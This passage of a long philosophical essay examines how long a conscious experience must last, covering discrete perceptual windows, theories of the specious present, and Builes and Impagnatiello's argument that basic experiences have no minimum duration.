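Even within one task, the number can depend on an arbitrary choice. In a 1961 study of the same kind of judgement, accuracy rose steadily as the gap between the stimuli grew, so the threshold is 20 ms if 75% correct counts as success and about 40 ms if the standard is 90%. *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration* attributes the longest windows, those found with the streams of lines, to how much the brain has to process. The different figures can all be right because they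 measure different things. The 40 ms figure probably reflects how finely the detectors separate events, the alpha cycle how the brain's readiness for new input varies, and the 400 ms figure how long it takes to combine the features of a moving object.

White's most damaging objection is to the idea that everything in one window seems simultaneous. If windows lasted 140 ms, two flashes 10 ms apart would share a window 93% of the time, and people would nearly always have to guess whether there was a gap. But several studies found that people can detect gaps of less than 6 ms. White suggests avoiding this problem by defining a window as the time between updates. A single unchanging percept could then include the information that one flash came 5 ms before another, as it already can in the two-stage model.

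White also cites work by Robert Efron, who had estimated that a percept lasts at least 130 ms. In 1971 Efron and Lee lit a line on a spinning disc with a strobe lamp. Each image stayed visible for a while after its flash, so people saw several lines at once. As the flashes came closer together, the number of visible lines changed smoothly. If vision worked in windows of a fixed length, the number should have changed in steps.

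A defender of the two-stage model could reply that its windows have no fixed length, and that the number of lines is another feature the brain computes before the percept occurs. This reply makes the model hard to refute, because the detectors could have computed in advance whatever people report about timing. Herzog and colleagues themselves accept that such experiments reveal only the features in the finished percept, not what people experience, if anything, while the brain assembles it.

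### Whether a continuous stream would do as well

*In the interest of saving time* (Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues, 2018) argues that all the evidence then available was compatible with continuous experience. On its account, a slight delay in experience is enough to explain colour phi. If the brain waited about 100 ms before settling what had happened at each moment, it could use later events to interpret earlier ones and still update experience continuously.

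Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, replied that a sliding window would at first contain only the first disk, then both, then only the second. People should therefore see a still disk, then a moving one, then another still one, but they see only the moving disk. This is a good argument against a window of fixed length that slides at a constant rate, but Fekete and colleagues have more flexible models in mind, in which the delay can change with context and the brain constantly revises its predictions. The reply also assumes that people remember what they saw, and they might see the first disk standing still for a few hundredths of a second and then forget it.

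The three-shift experiment, published later in 2019, is harder to explain with a continuous model. Such a model would have to account for why shifts 330 ms apart combine when shifts 160 ms apart do not.

Fekete and colleagues also object that one percept can't contain a whole movement. If a single brain state underlay the experience of a disk passing through many positions, the experience would change while the brain did not, so experience would no longer depend on the brain. They think the brain would have to switch from state to state as the disk moved, which means roughly 29 switches a second for ten positions in a cycle of about 350 ms. Using recordings from the first visual area of a monkey's cortex, they calculated that this area could switch cleanly twice a second, but that at 20 times a second the responses would blur into one another.

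Doerig and colleagues deny that the brain has to switch. A motion detector can signal movement to the right with a single steady output, and a different output would signal a different movement. The retentional model of the specious present also allows this, because it holds that a brief experience can represent a longer interval. Doerig and colleagues add that the experience of motion only seems to last. This brings them close to illusionism, which holds that conscious experiences, as philosophers usually conceive of them, only seem to exist. But someone who thinks that experiences are real could still accept their point about motion detectors.

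A third objection applies even if every percept is discrete. A person at a football match sees the players, hears the crowd and feels the cold, and these percepts don't all update at the same moment. With 40 such streams, each updating every 400 ms, something in experience would change every 10 ms on average. Fekete and colleagues doubt that this would differ meaningfully from continuous experience. If streams update at different times, a window for line shifts also need not be a window for experience as a whole.

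### How often experience changes and how short it can be

If the two-stage model is right, the content of what a person sees changes about every 400 ms, but that rate does not establish how short an experience can be.

Herzog and colleagues describe two possibilities, and the experiments fit both. A percept might last about 400 ms, staying the same until the next one replaces it, like the display of a digital watch that changes once a minute while the watch continuously counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal. Or it might last only a moment, perhaps 1 ms or less, with no perception until the next one.

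Even on the first possibility, 400 ms would be the usual length of a percept, not the minimum. If the watch's battery fails one second after the display changes to 23:08, the watch has still shown 23:08 for one second. In the same way, a person who lost consciousness 5 ms after a new percept began might have had it for 5 ms. The time between updates would be a minimum only if a percept had to last until the next update to count as an experience, and none of these experiments supports that.

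A minimum might come instead from the unconscious analysis before the percept. If that analysis is part of the process that produces the experience, the process takes up to 400 ms, however short the experience itself is. But the analysis may only be preparation, like the first ten pulses in Gomes's example of the nerve and the muscle. Herzog and colleagues leave this open too. They suggest that settling into an attractor state might trigger a signal that makes the content conscious, or that the attractor states might themselves be the conscious states. In the second case, if a brain could be put directly into the right state, it would have the experience without the analysis. Even then there might be a minimum. Fekete and colleagues point out that a network has settled only if its pattern of firing stays stable for some discernible time, though they don't say how long.

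By 2020 Herzog and his co-authors were describing gaps between conscious percepts, as if people were briefly unconscious many times a minute. Mogensen replies that the evidence shows at most that the content of experience changes in jumps. Consciousness might work by "sample and hold", like a liquid crystal display, which keeps showing one image until it refreshes. Herzog and colleagues had used the same comparison in 2016.

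Mogensen is right that the experiments with line shifts don't reveal any gaps, but they also don't show that the brain holds each percept until the next one. The fact that experience seems continuous doesn't rule out gaps either because, as Mogensen notes, an experience of something as uninterrupted may itself have gaps. If there are gaps, ordinary human percepts are already shorter than the windows that produce them, perhaps much shorter.

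Kent and Wittmann doubt that the windows are experiences. They regard units of up to a few hundred milliseconds as unconscious "functional moments", including the stable patterns of about 125 ms in scalp recordings. The brain joins these units into the longer specious present, and they hold that only the specious present is conscious. If they are right, a window is the smallest unit of processing, and even the shortest experience lasts several windows.

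## The view that the smallest experience is an extended present

If Kent and Wittmann are right that only the specious present is conscious, then even the smallest experience is long enough to contain a change. Philosophers have an older argument for this conclusion, usually summarized by the slogan that a succession of experiences is not an experience of succession. Suppose one person hears the note C and immediately falls unconscious, and a second person wakes up just in time to hear a D. One experience follows the other, but neither person hears the C give way to the D. Giving both experiences to one person doesn't obviously change this if the first is over before the second begins.

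Similarly, the philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out that we see the second hand of a watch moving, but only work out that the hour hand has moved by comparing where it is with where it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present* describes a patient known as L.M., who could no longer see motion in this direct way after damage to a brain area that specialises in it. Tea looked frozen to her as she poured it, and people in a room were "suddenly here or there" without her having seen them move. She seems to have had a series of experiences without experiencing one thing as following another.

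Experiencing a change is more than having one experience after another, but it might still take no time. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the bank beside it, the bank seems to flow upwards without getting any higher. Some philosophers infer that the brain can add an impression of motion to an otherwise still picture, in which case a momentary experience could present motion. Philippe Chuard thinks that we never experience change directly, and that a rapid series of snapshots, together with memories of the earlier ones, makes it seem as if we do. Hoerl, in *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself, is Not a Feeling of Succession* (2013), warns that people use the slogan in his title for three different arguments, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a particular account of the experience of change.

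James took the term "specious present" from E. R. Clay, who thought that what we experience as present is a stretch of the recent past. Clay wrote that all the notes in a bar of a song seem to the listener to be present. James compared this stretch, which we experience as a whole, to a boat with a bow and a stern. In the early 1900s Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, tried to say what the experienced present consists of. He thought that at each moment of a melody you have an impression of the current note, a "retention" that presents the previous notes as just past, and some openness to what comes next. Broad proposed in 1923 that awareness consists of momentary acts, each of which takes in a short stretch of time. Critics objected that a brief flash would fall within many of these acts, so people should see it repeatedly.

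### Two models of hearing a change

Extensionalists such as Barry Dainton and Ian Phillips hold that the experience of a change is spread over the same stretch of time as the change it presents. When you hear a C give way to a D, the first part of your experience is of the C and a later part is of the D. You experience these parts together, though not simultaneously. On Dainton's version, if you hear C, D and E, and your specious present is two notes long, you have an experience of C followed by D and an experience of D followed by E. These share a single hearing of the D, so you hear it only once.

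Phillips, in *Perceiving Temporal Properties* (2010), traces the rival theories to an assumption he thinks is false, that anyone who experiences a succession must experience it at a moment. He argues that when you hear a C and then a D, you can find out how your experience unfolded only by attending to how the notes themselves seemed to unfold. You will therefore judge that you experienced the C before the D. He adds that experience can't systematically mislead us about its own nature, so the judgement must be correct. A defender of the two-stage model would reject this last step, because on that model people experience a movement as unfolding even though all of it became conscious at once.

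Retentionalists hold that a brief or momentary experience can represent a longer interval. Michael Tye argues that an experience of one flash following another need not itself be successive, just as an experience of a red flash need not be red. Rick Grush compares the brain to a control system that constantly estimates the path of a moving object over a short interval. Each estimate covers the whole interval and can revise the one before. When people feel taps hopping up the arm, Grush thinks they first experience the second tap at the wrist, then experience it as having been further up, and forget having felt it at the wrist.

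Suppose you hear the C give way to the D over half a second. On the extensional model, your experience of the whole change also lasts about half a second. If something cut it off after a tenth of a second, you would have experienced the C at most. On the retentional model, the experience represents half a second but might itself last 20 ms or no time at all. Broad's momentary acts are also shorter than the change they present. So only an extensionalist can treat the length of the specious present as the length of an experience.

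Even for an extensionalist, the estimated length of the specious present isn't automatically a minimum. Most people who estimate it want to know the *longest* change that a person can take in as a whole. People can also perceive shorter changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they can tell which of two stimuli came first when the two are only about 30 ms apart. An extensionalist looking for the shortest experience of change should start from that figure, but allow for brief stimuli producing experiences that last longer than the stimuli do.

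The minimum also depends on whether the parts of an extended experience are themselves experiences. Dainton thinks they are, so hearing the C could be a shorter experience within the experience of C–D. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he says that the smallest parts of a stream of consciousness have some finite length. Builes and Impagnatiello read the same work as allowing experiences to be divided without end, which would mean that there is no minimum.

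Phillips's version of this view supports a minimum duration. He thinks that stretches of experience lasting several hundred milliseconds are more fundamental than anything that happens within them, so what you experience at an instant depends on the stretch containing that instant. Chuard (2011), in *Temporal Experiences and Their Parts*, objects to the extensionalists' claim that the whole experience is more than its parts in succession. Phillips's view also implies that what you experience now depends partly on what happens next, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

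The two models might each be true of different experiences. Gerardo Viera argues that the brain has many separate ways of keeping time. Some work like ripples on a lake, whose pattern at any moment depends on how long ago a stone fell in. Viera thinks that experiences based on such processes would be extended as extensionalists describe. But when a flash follows shortly after someone presses a button, the two can seem closer together than they were, or in the wrong order. Viera takes this as evidence that the timing of experiences doesn't always match the timing of what they present. If he is right, the length of what someone experiences would determine the length of the experience only in some cases.

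### How long the specious present lasts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects estimates that differ by a factor of more than ten.

| Estimate | Proposed by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 300 ms | Galen Strawson | Reflection on experience |
| 500 ms or less | Barry Dainton | Reflection on experience |
| 750 ms | Vittorio Benussi | Experiments with very brief displays |
| 1 to 1.5 s | Michael Lockwood | Reflection on experience |
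| 2 to 3 s | Ernst Pöppel | Several kinds of experiment on timing and grouping |
| Up to 5 s | Paul Fraisse | A review of research on perceiving durations |

James's own figure was higher still, at about 12 seconds according to the encyclopedia and about 6 according to the psychologist Peter White.

Benussi, who worked in Graz in the early twentieth century, came closest to measuring the relevant duration. He was looking for the longest change that people apprehend as a unit, and he knew that an experience can outlast its stimulus. Others gave the same figure on weaker evidence. Their figure seems to come from experiments in the 1880s that tested which intervals people estimate most accurately, and later researchers failed to replicate the results.

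Pöppel thought several kinds of evidence pointed to an extended present of two to three seconds. People can accurately reproduce the length of a sound or a light up to about that limit. They hear identical metronome clicks in groups that last no more than about 2.5 seconds. Ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, switch appearance roughly every three seconds.

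None of these experiments measures how much change a person experiences at once. The encyclopedia describes a simple check in which you clap three times, about a second apart, and ask yourself whether you are still directly aware of the first clap when you hear the third. Most people will probably say that they remember the first clap but no longer hear it.

The evidence for a three-second limit is also weaker than Pöppel believed, as White (2017) found in his review, *The three-second "subjective present"*. In the studies of reproduced durations that Pöppel cited, people experienced a stimulus for between 1 and 5.5 seconds and then tried to reproduce its duration. The researchers fitted two straight lines to the results, with a bend at three seconds. White saw no bend, only underestimation that grew steadily as the stimulus got longer.

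Better evidence for a boundary comes from a 1930 study by Herbert Woodrow. When people reproduced durations of up to two seconds, their answers varied by 8 to 10%. For longer durations, which they said felt like guesswork, their answers varied by 16 to 17%. If the brain handles short durations automatically, a distracting task should interfere only with the long ones. One study's results fit this prediction, but three others found that distraction had similar effects on durations of around two seconds and on longer ones. A change in how well people reproduce durations might also reflect the limits of memory or attention rather than the limits of what they experience as present.

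White concludes that no single duration is special. The brain combines sounds over about 700 ms to hear a word. It usually needs about 100 ms to detect visual motion, but it can combine information over as much as three seconds when the display is noisy. White thinks the amount of information, not elapsed time, sets the length of these windows. If so, even an extensionalist can't derive a single minimum in clock time from the specious present.

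### The argument from the brain's own timing

A retentionalist can have a different reason to believe in a minimum. Lee (2014), in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*, argues that an experience of change has no successive experiences as parts, but he also thinks that every experience takes time. His argument has two premises:

1. The physical correlate of every experience, meaning the brain activity that goes with it, takes time. Neurons can't fire in an instant.
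2. Every experience occupies the same interval as its physical correlate. This is the *temporal identity principle*.

It follows that no experience is instantaneous, whatever it represents. An experience could represent a full second of music and still last only as long as the brain activity underlying it, perhaps 50 ms.

This makes every experience extended but doesn't by itself set a minimum duration. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, suggests that there is a minimum because the shorter stages of the brain process may be too short to produce any experience. He calls the resulting experiences atoms because, although they last for some time, they contain no shorter experiences. A new atom can start before the last has finished, so a minimum duration doesn't imply that experience comes in separate windows.

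Lee thinks that experiences of change are atomic because the brain has to compare earlier and later signals to detect a change. When a dot moves across your visual field, the signals from its successive positions arrive one after another. The brain combines them into a representation that encodes the whole movement at once, and Lee thinks the experience depends on this final representation. The atomic experience would then last as long as that representation, not as long as the movement or the earlier processing.

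The argument leaves open how long this is. A single neuron fires in about a millisecond, while Libet thought the necessary activity could take half a second. Lee uses atoms of 1 ms in one example, but only as an illustration.

Anyone who identifies experiences with brain processes has to accept the second premise. Other physicalists think that experiences depend on brain processes without being identical to them. Builes and Impagnatiello point out that when one thing depends on another in this way, the two usually occur over the same period. A party, for example, lasts exactly as long as the guests' activities that make it a party. But there are exceptions. What a word means today may depend on how people have used it for decades, and an experience might similarly depend on earlier brain activity.

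According to a weaker principle that Builes and Impagnatiello also describe, the period of an experience must include the whole period of its correlate. This would be enough for the argument. To see why someone might accept it, suppose that you feel a pain from noon until one second past noon, but the pain depends on brain activity that began before noon. Someone else could lack that earlier activity but have exactly the same brain activity as you during that second, and that person would feel no pain. Anyone who finds this unacceptable should accept the weaker principle, which rules out the delayed pleasure that *Sub-experiences and Minimal Duration* proposed.

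The first premise is more open to doubt. In a report on a 2013 workshop where Lee presented the argument, Connolly, Arsenault and colleagues ask how anyone could know that a stretch of neural activity is the correlate of an experience and not its cause or effect. Even if experiences were instantaneous, researchers would see extended activity leading up to them. Gomes raised the same difficulty about Libet's pulses, most of which may have been preparation for the experience.

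*On the Temporal Boundaries of Simple Experiences* raises a problem for both premises together. It argues that simple experiences begin and end more sharply than neural events do. A neuron's activity rises and falls gradually, so there may be no exact moment when a group of neurons starts firing. If an experience does have an exact beginning, it can't occupy the same interval as the firing. But it's hard to be confident that experiences begin and end so sharply, because Penner's listeners couldn't agree on when a burst of noise stopped.

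### Whether a pain could last no time at all

Some philosophers think we can know that experience takes time without studying the brain. Strawson assumes that no experience can occur at an instant. Jeremy Butterfield, using the example of grief, calls it "undeniable and maybe even necessary" that conscious states have duration. Builes and Impagnatiello reject this view, but they point out in its favour that it is hard to imagine a person who exists for only an instant and is in intense pain at that instant.

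Pain is a better test than grief of whether every experience must have duration, because pain could be a basic experience. Grief involves remembering someone, missing them and realising again that they have gone, so it takes time because it has several parts, much as a song does. Our inability to imagine a pain with no duration may be due to the limits of imagination rather than the nature of pain. Imagining anything takes time, and we can't picture a point with no width either, although geometry includes such points.

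Builes and Impagnatiello explain the intuition differently. Suppose an exact copy of you at one instant of a toothache came into existence and vanished in the same instant. It seems wrong to say the copy was in pain. They reply that such a copy may be impossible. If the physical states behind pain have causal powers that guarantee certain effects, anything with those states will exist for at least a short time. Pain could then be fully present *at* an instant even though nobody could be in pain for *only* an instant. This reply depends on a disputed view about causation, but it shows that the intuition is compatible with instantaneous experiences.

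Even if the intuition is correct, it shows only that pain takes time, not that there is a shortest pain. Similarly, a car that existed for only an instant couldn't be travelling at 60 miles an hour, but there is no shortest time for which a car can travel at that speed. Builes and Impagnatiello themselves say that a very short pain is easy to conceive of. Anyone who claims that there is a minimum therefore needs another argument, such as Lee's.

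### A pleasure in which nothing changes

The argument from succession used the example of two notes. But does an unchanging pleasure, such as that of a steady warmth, need a specious present?

There is a good case that not every experience needs an extended present. Treanor (2018), in *The Whence and Whither of Experience*, observes that a toothache or intense pleasure seems to be present throughout the time it lasts, whereas the first minute of a football match contains only a small part of the match. If all of the pleasure is there at every moment, it has no earlier and later parts that the person needs to experience together. L.M.'s case also suggests that an experience can keep much of its content without the experience of change, since she could easily identify a car but couldn't judge how fast it was going.

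However, even an unchanging experience may involve a sense of time passing. When a violinist holds a note, you hear it continuing. The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy held that experience is constantly renewed even when its content stays the same, and Dainton finds a similar flow in his own experience. If this flow is part of what it is like to feel pleasure, a steady pleasure has earlier and later parts, as a melody does.

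C. A. McKenna adds that people go blind but never seem to go "timeless", which suggests that the sense of time is closely tied to whatever makes us conscious. Viera also notes that no known brain damage completely removes the ability to perceive time, but his explanation is that if the brain has many separate timing mechanisms, an injury is unlikely to destroy them all.

The case against needing a specious present seems stronger. Someone enjoying the warmth may notice that it is continuing, but this could be a second experience accompanying the pleasure. People absorbed in a pleasure often lose track of time, and the pleasure doesn't seem to lessen. But someone can lose track of time over several minutes and still have a sense of flow from one moment to the next, so this evidence isn't decisive. Nobody has found a person who feels pleasure without any such sense, and it is unclear how one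 would recognise them.

A pleasure that doesn't need a specious present might still have a minimum duration. In the discussion below *Sub-experiences and Minimal Duration*, one reader suggests that a second of pleasure could consist of parts that are not pleasures, since wholes often have properties their parts lack. The post's author replies that a constant, uninterrupted experience seems special, because someone who has it over a period should have it at every moment of that period.

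Treanor points out that the natural idea that a steady pleasure is complete at every instant conflicts with the view that physical processes are responsible for experience, since a physical process has parts spread over time, as a football match does. Someone who accepts both of Lee's premises must say that the pleasure only seems to be complete at every instant. Its minimum duration would then be that of the shortest brain process that produces it, which could be far shorter than any estimate of the specious present.

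## The view that experience has no minimum duration

If a steady pleasure is complete at every instant, as it seems to be, then it doesn't have to last for any particular length of time. Builes and Impagnatiello, in a paper forthcoming in *Analytic Philosophy*, argue that no basic experience has a minimum duration. They think a minimum would have the absurd implication that anyone who is conscious now has always been conscious. In their view, the only way to avoid this is to accept that whether you are conscious now can depend entirely on what happens next.

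### From a minimum duration to an infinite past

People who hold this view argue against a claim called *Minimal Positive Duration*. According to this claim, there is a length of time L, greater than zero, and every basic experience that makes you conscious lasts at least L. The experience has to include the present moment, but it may have started earlier and continue afterwards.

Their argument also needs a principle they call *Not Wholly Future Dependent*. Under this principle, if you are conscious at a certain time, at least one of the experiences that make you conscious then must not continue past that time, though your other experiences can. Suppose you hear a sound from 0 to 1 second and feel an itch from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. At 1 second, the itch will continue for another half second, but the sound ends there and is enough to make you conscious, so your consciousness at that moment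 doesn't depend entirely on what happens later.

Builes and Impagnatiello support the principle with a case called Two Rooms. You are staring at a bright red wall, and a perfect duplicate of you is doing the same in an exactly similar room. Nothing unusual happens in either room up to and including noon, but immediately after noon a bomb destroys the duplicate. It seems that the duplicate must have been conscious at noon, because you were, and the two of you were exactly alike until then. Suppose that a random quantum event gives the bomb a 50% chance of going off. If the duplicate is conscious at noon only if the bomb doesn't go off, then at noon there is a 50% chance that it is conscious at that very moment. Builes and Impagnatiello don't think that present consciousness can be a matter of chance in this way.

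The argument then runs as follows:

1. Whenever a person is conscious, she is having a basic experience that lasts at least L (Minimal Positive Duration).
2. At least one experience that makes her conscious at a time does not continue past that time (Not Wholly Future Dependent).
3. So if she is conscious at time *t*, she is having an experience that ends at *t* and began at least L earlier. She was therefore conscious throughout the period from *t* − L to *t*.
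4. Since she was conscious at *t* − L, the same reasoning shows that she was conscious at *t* − 2L, at *t* − 3L, and so on without end.
5. So anyone who is conscious now has been conscious for an infinite time.

Suppose the minimum duration L is 100 ms and you are conscious at noon. Then you were conscious a tenth of a second before noon, and a tenth of a second before that. Repeating this step 324,000 times implies that you were conscious at three in the morning, when you may have been in a dreamless sleep. About 9.5 billion steps take a 30-year-old back to birth, and by the same reasoning they were conscious before they were born, and even before the Big Bang.

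The problem arises when consciousness begins. Suppose you wake up at exactly seven o'clock. If you are conscious 20 ms later, you are having an experience that lasts at least 100 ms. It can't have started before seven, so it has to continue for at least another 80 ms. Whether you are conscious at that point therefore depends on what happens during those 80 ms, which the principle rules out.

The argument doesn't show that an experience can occur at an instant, because every experience could take time without there being a limit to how short one can be. Suppose you had no experiences before seven. At 20 ms past seven, you might be conscious because of an experience that has lasted 10 ms, and at 2 ms past seven because of one that has lasted 1 ms. Surprisingly, this position requires people to have infinitely many basic experiences. If you had only a finite number in your life, and each took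 some time, the length of the shortest would be your minimum.

### Whether the argument is a paradox of the heap

We should be suspicious of an argument that takes many small steps from an obvious truth to an obvious falsehood. The ancient sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, is one example. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain can't turn a heap into something else, so by removing grains one at a time we can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. Most people blame the vagueness of the word "heap", and "conscious" may be vague too.

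Builes and Impagnatiello reply that consciousness doesn't seem to have borderline cases. They borrow an analogy from the philosopher Jonathan Simon, who compares being conscious to a light being on. A light can be dim, but if it glows at all, it is on. This won't persuade someone who thinks that waking up includes a period when there is no definite answer to whether the person is conscious yet.

They also reply that the argument doesn't need an exact minimum. If experiences have fuzzy edges, it may be impossible to say whether the shortest lasts 90 ms or 110 ms. But anyone who thinks the figure is around 100 ms will agree that it is definitely more than 1 ms, and the argument works just as well with L set at 1 ms. Builes and Impagnatiello suggest going as low as half the Planck time, which is far shorter than any process in the brain.

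Step 3 above follows from the two premises and doesn't rely on 100 ms being too short to matter, whereas we accept each step in the heap argument because one grain seems too small to matter. This difference helps their case, because a critic has to reject one of the premises or explain why it isn't definitely true.

### Accepting that the present depends on the next moment

Someone who believes in a minimum can reject the principle about the future. Doing so is less of a problem than Two Rooms suggests. By noon, you and the duplicate have both been staring at the wall for some time, so a believer in a 100 ms minimum can agree that the duplicate was conscious at noon, because an experience that began 100 ms earlier had just finished.

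The believer in a minimum duration has to answer differently about a duplicate that wakes up and is destroyed 50 ms later. Its life was too short for a 100 ms experience, so it was never conscious. This is much less shocking than the claim that the duplicate staring at the wall wasn't conscious. Libet thought that such brief brain activity produces no feeling, which may be wrong but isn't absurd. It is still strange that if you woke up at the same time and survived, you were conscious during your first 50 ms, while the duplicate, in exactly the same state, wasn't. *Sub-experiences and Minimal Duration* also points out that if the future is open, there may be no fact about whether you are feeling anything until later events settle it.

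The dualist solution in that post, on which brain activity causes pleasure after a delay, would remove some of the strangeness. The activity needed for a pleasure would already have happened by the time the pleasure began, so a bomb could no longer prevent it. But a person whose brain was destroyed might go on feeling pleasure for another tenth of a second.

Builes and Impagnatiello consider a related reply to Two Rooms. On this reply, you and the duplicate are both conscious at noon but are having different experiences, because the duplicate's ends at noon and yours continues. They object that the two of you are exactly alike up to noon, so only later events could explain the difference. Which experience you are having would therefore still depend on the future, even though whether you are conscious would not.

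Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, accepts that what someone experiences at an instant depends on the longer experience containing it, because he treats stretches of about half a second as more basic than the instants within them. For example, if a batsman watches a ball travel towards him for half a second, he experiences its motion at each instant, but only because that instant is part of the longer experience.

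Phillips applies this to the illusion of taps hopping up the arm. People who are tapped only at the wrist feel every tap there, but if later taps come further up the arm, most of the wrist taps seem spread along it. This raises the question of where the person felt the second tap just after it happened. A common answer is that experience lags behind events, and Phillips calculates that the lag would have to be at least 240 ms for the brain to take the later taps into account. He thinks no such lag is necessary, because the question has no answer until we know what the person experienced over the whole stretch.

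The illusion is compatible with Phillips's view but only weakly supports it, because a delay or a quickly forgotten first impression would explain the illusion equally well. It also concerns *what* a person feels, so someone could agree that later taps help determine where a tap is felt and still deny that a later explosion could determine whether anybody felt anything.

In *Experiential holism in time*, Chuard (2022) argues that this dependence on the future conflicts with how brains work. Interrupting brain activity just before an experience would prevent it, but interrupting it just after would be too late, because the activity responsible for the experience would already have happened. Phillips replies that this causal picture applies only to longer stretches of experience, not to their parts. Chuard finds that mysterious, because the parts also seem to be produced by brain activity.

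Chuard's thought experiment is less decisive than it looks because it assumes that the activity responsible for an experience at a given moment is over by that moment. Anyone who thinks the activity must last 100 ms will deny that assumption for the first 99 ms.

A second objection from Chuard is harder to answer. Take an experience that lasts half a second. After 300 ms, the person has already had a shorter stretch of experience. Chuard asks why that stretch couldn't settle what she is experiencing at that moment, without the next 200 ms. Phillips needs to explain why only the full half-second counts.

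### Why it matters what kind of thing consciousness is

Builes and Impagnatiello think the best way to defend a minimum duration is to adopt a deflationary view of consciousness. On this view, consciousness is a vague, higher-level biological phenomenon, like digestion or photosynthesis, and we can explain it in terms of simpler things. Many properties like this depend on the future. Whether a plane is five minutes from take-off, for example, depends on what happens over the next five minutes, and nobody finds that mysterious. But a particle's mass or electric charge doesn't seem to depend on what happens to it later. If consciousness is a fundamental property, as dualists and some others believe, it would be odd for it to depend on the future.

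Running is a closer comparison. A walker always has at least one foot on the ground, while a runner at times has neither. So whether someone's first step is the start of a run might depend on what she does next. Chuard replies that there are usually differences from the beginning, such as how far she leans forward and which muscles she tenses. Or perhaps she is neither walking nor running until the next phase of the movement.

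But if she dies before that next phase, most people would probably say it hardly matters whether she was running, because we already know everything about how she moved. A deflationary physicalist can say the same about the duplicate that existed for only 50 ms. We know what its brain did, and the rest is a question about how to use the word "conscious". This answer is consistent, but much harder to accept when the question is whether the duplicate was in pain.

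### Experiences at an instant

Builes and Impagnatiello reject a minimum duration in favor of a view they call *Time-Slice Internalism*. On this view, you have your basic experiences at instants, not over stretches of time. What you experience at an instant depends only on your physical state at that instant and any laws that connect physical states with experiences. A headache can still last an hour. You are then in pain at every instant of that hour, just as a stone has its mass at every instant.

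The view is attractive partly because it explains why the duplicate in Two Rooms is conscious at noon. It also avoids an arbitrary number. If consciousness is fundamental, it is hard to see why the shortest experience should last, say, 173 ms rather than some other length of time. Other fundamental properties, such as mass and charge, have no minimum duration. But this second reason applies only if you already think consciousness is fundamental. Anyone who thinks it is a biological process like digestion will expect its timing to depend on messy facts about cells.

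Builes and Impagnatiello add that time might come in smallest units, as some approaches to quantum gravity suggest. If it does, they would say that a basic experience lasts for a single unit. Experience would then have a minimum duration only because time has one.

Chuard's own view, the snapshot view, is more cautious. He holds that basic experiences are "very short, perhaps even instantaneous", and that a longer experience is just a succession of them. The properties of the short experiences, and the relations between them, fully determine what the longer one is like. Retentionalists also disagree about whether experiences are instantaneous or merely very short, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*.

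The snapshot view conflicts with a minimum duration only if snapshots are instantaneous or can be shorter than any given length. If every snapshot lasted at least 1 ms, then 1 ms would be a minimum, and the infinite-past argument would apply to it.

The main objection to snapshots is that a series of them doesn't seem to add up to an experience of change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Dainton's in which five people stand in line facing a tennis match with their eyes closed. Each in turn opens their eyes for a moment. Together they have five successive glimpses of the game, but nobody sees the ball move.

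Chuard can reply that one person's snapshots affect each other, whereas each person in the line sees only their own. He makes a similar point about the second hand of a clock, which seems to move constantly even though it moves too little in a very short time for anyone to notice. Phillips concludes that each brief part of the experience gets its sense of motion from the longer experience it belongs to. Chuard thinks the earlier parts can provide it, since some of them showed the hand in visibly different places. If he is right, seeing motion doesn't require any later experience, though it may require earlier experience.

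### The Instant Twin and the Frozen Twin

If your physical state at an instant is enough for pain, then a copy of you in that state should be in pain, no matter how strange the rest of its existence is. Two cases make this hard to believe. The Instant Twin is a copy that exists only for a single instant of a toothache. The Frozen Twin is a copy that exists forever but never moves.

In *Derivatives and Consciousness*, Builes describes the Frozen Twin of someone undergoing a very painful procedure. Its mouth is open in a scream, and the tears on its face don't fall. No signals travel through its brain, and it isn't disposed to pull away from anything. Time-Slice Internalism seems to imply that the twin will be in agony forever.

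Builes and Impagnatiello answer both cases by appealing to causal powers, which would make an exact copy of you keep changing much as you do. Even a copy in empty space would do so at first, because its new surroundings couldn't affect it faster than light. This reply requires them to reject the "Humean" view (named after David Hume) that a thing's state at one moment never guarantees what comes next. On the Humean view, both twins are possible, and Time-Slice Internalism implies that both are in pain.

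They say that anyone who thinks experience depends only on the state of the body already has a reason to reject the Humean view. Every plausible theory connects pain with what certain brain states tend to cause, and on the Humean view those tendencies aren't part of the states themselves.

This reply doesn't undermine Two Rooms. A duplicate with causal powers can't simply disappear directly after noon, but Builes and Impagnatiello note that it would be enough for the duplicate to be destroyed half of L later. If L is 100 ms, the bomb has 50 ms to destroy the duplicate, and each step back in time covers 50 ms instead of 100.

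Builes gives another reply to the Frozen Twin, based on an old puzzle about motion. On the standard view, an arrow's speed at an instant is just a fact about where the arrow is shortly before and after. A flying arrow and a stationary one could then be exactly alike at one instant, and so could you and the Frozen Twin. On another view, speed belongs to the arrow at the instant itself, perhaps as a disposition to follow a certain path. The Frozen Twin's parts have no speed, so on this view it isn't an exact copy of you at any instant and doesn't have to be in pain.

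The reply from speed seems more useful than the one from causal powers. It allows that a motionless body could exist and explains why such a body might feel nothing. That explanation also bears on whether a paused computation could be conscious. But the reply works only if instants contain more than the standard view of motion allows.

### What reports can reveal about very short experiences

Builes and Impagnatiello think the strongest objection to their view may be Lee's argument in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* that the brain activity behind experiences takes time. They reply that researchers learn about experiences mainly from what people can notice and report, and that noticing and reporting are slow. If a person had a different experience every millisecond, she couldn't report each one. The brain activity that researchers link to experience would therefore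 appear to last much longer than a millisecond, however short the experiences were.

They compare current theories of consciousness to Newton's theory of gravity, which is accurate enough for most purposes even though Einstein's theory replaced it. A theory that links seeing a face to 200 ms of activity might likewise be roughly right about seeing a face but miss the much shorter experiences that make it up. They add that these theories rely on vague terms such as "neuron" and "representation", so the theories must be incomplete anyway if consciousness is never vague.

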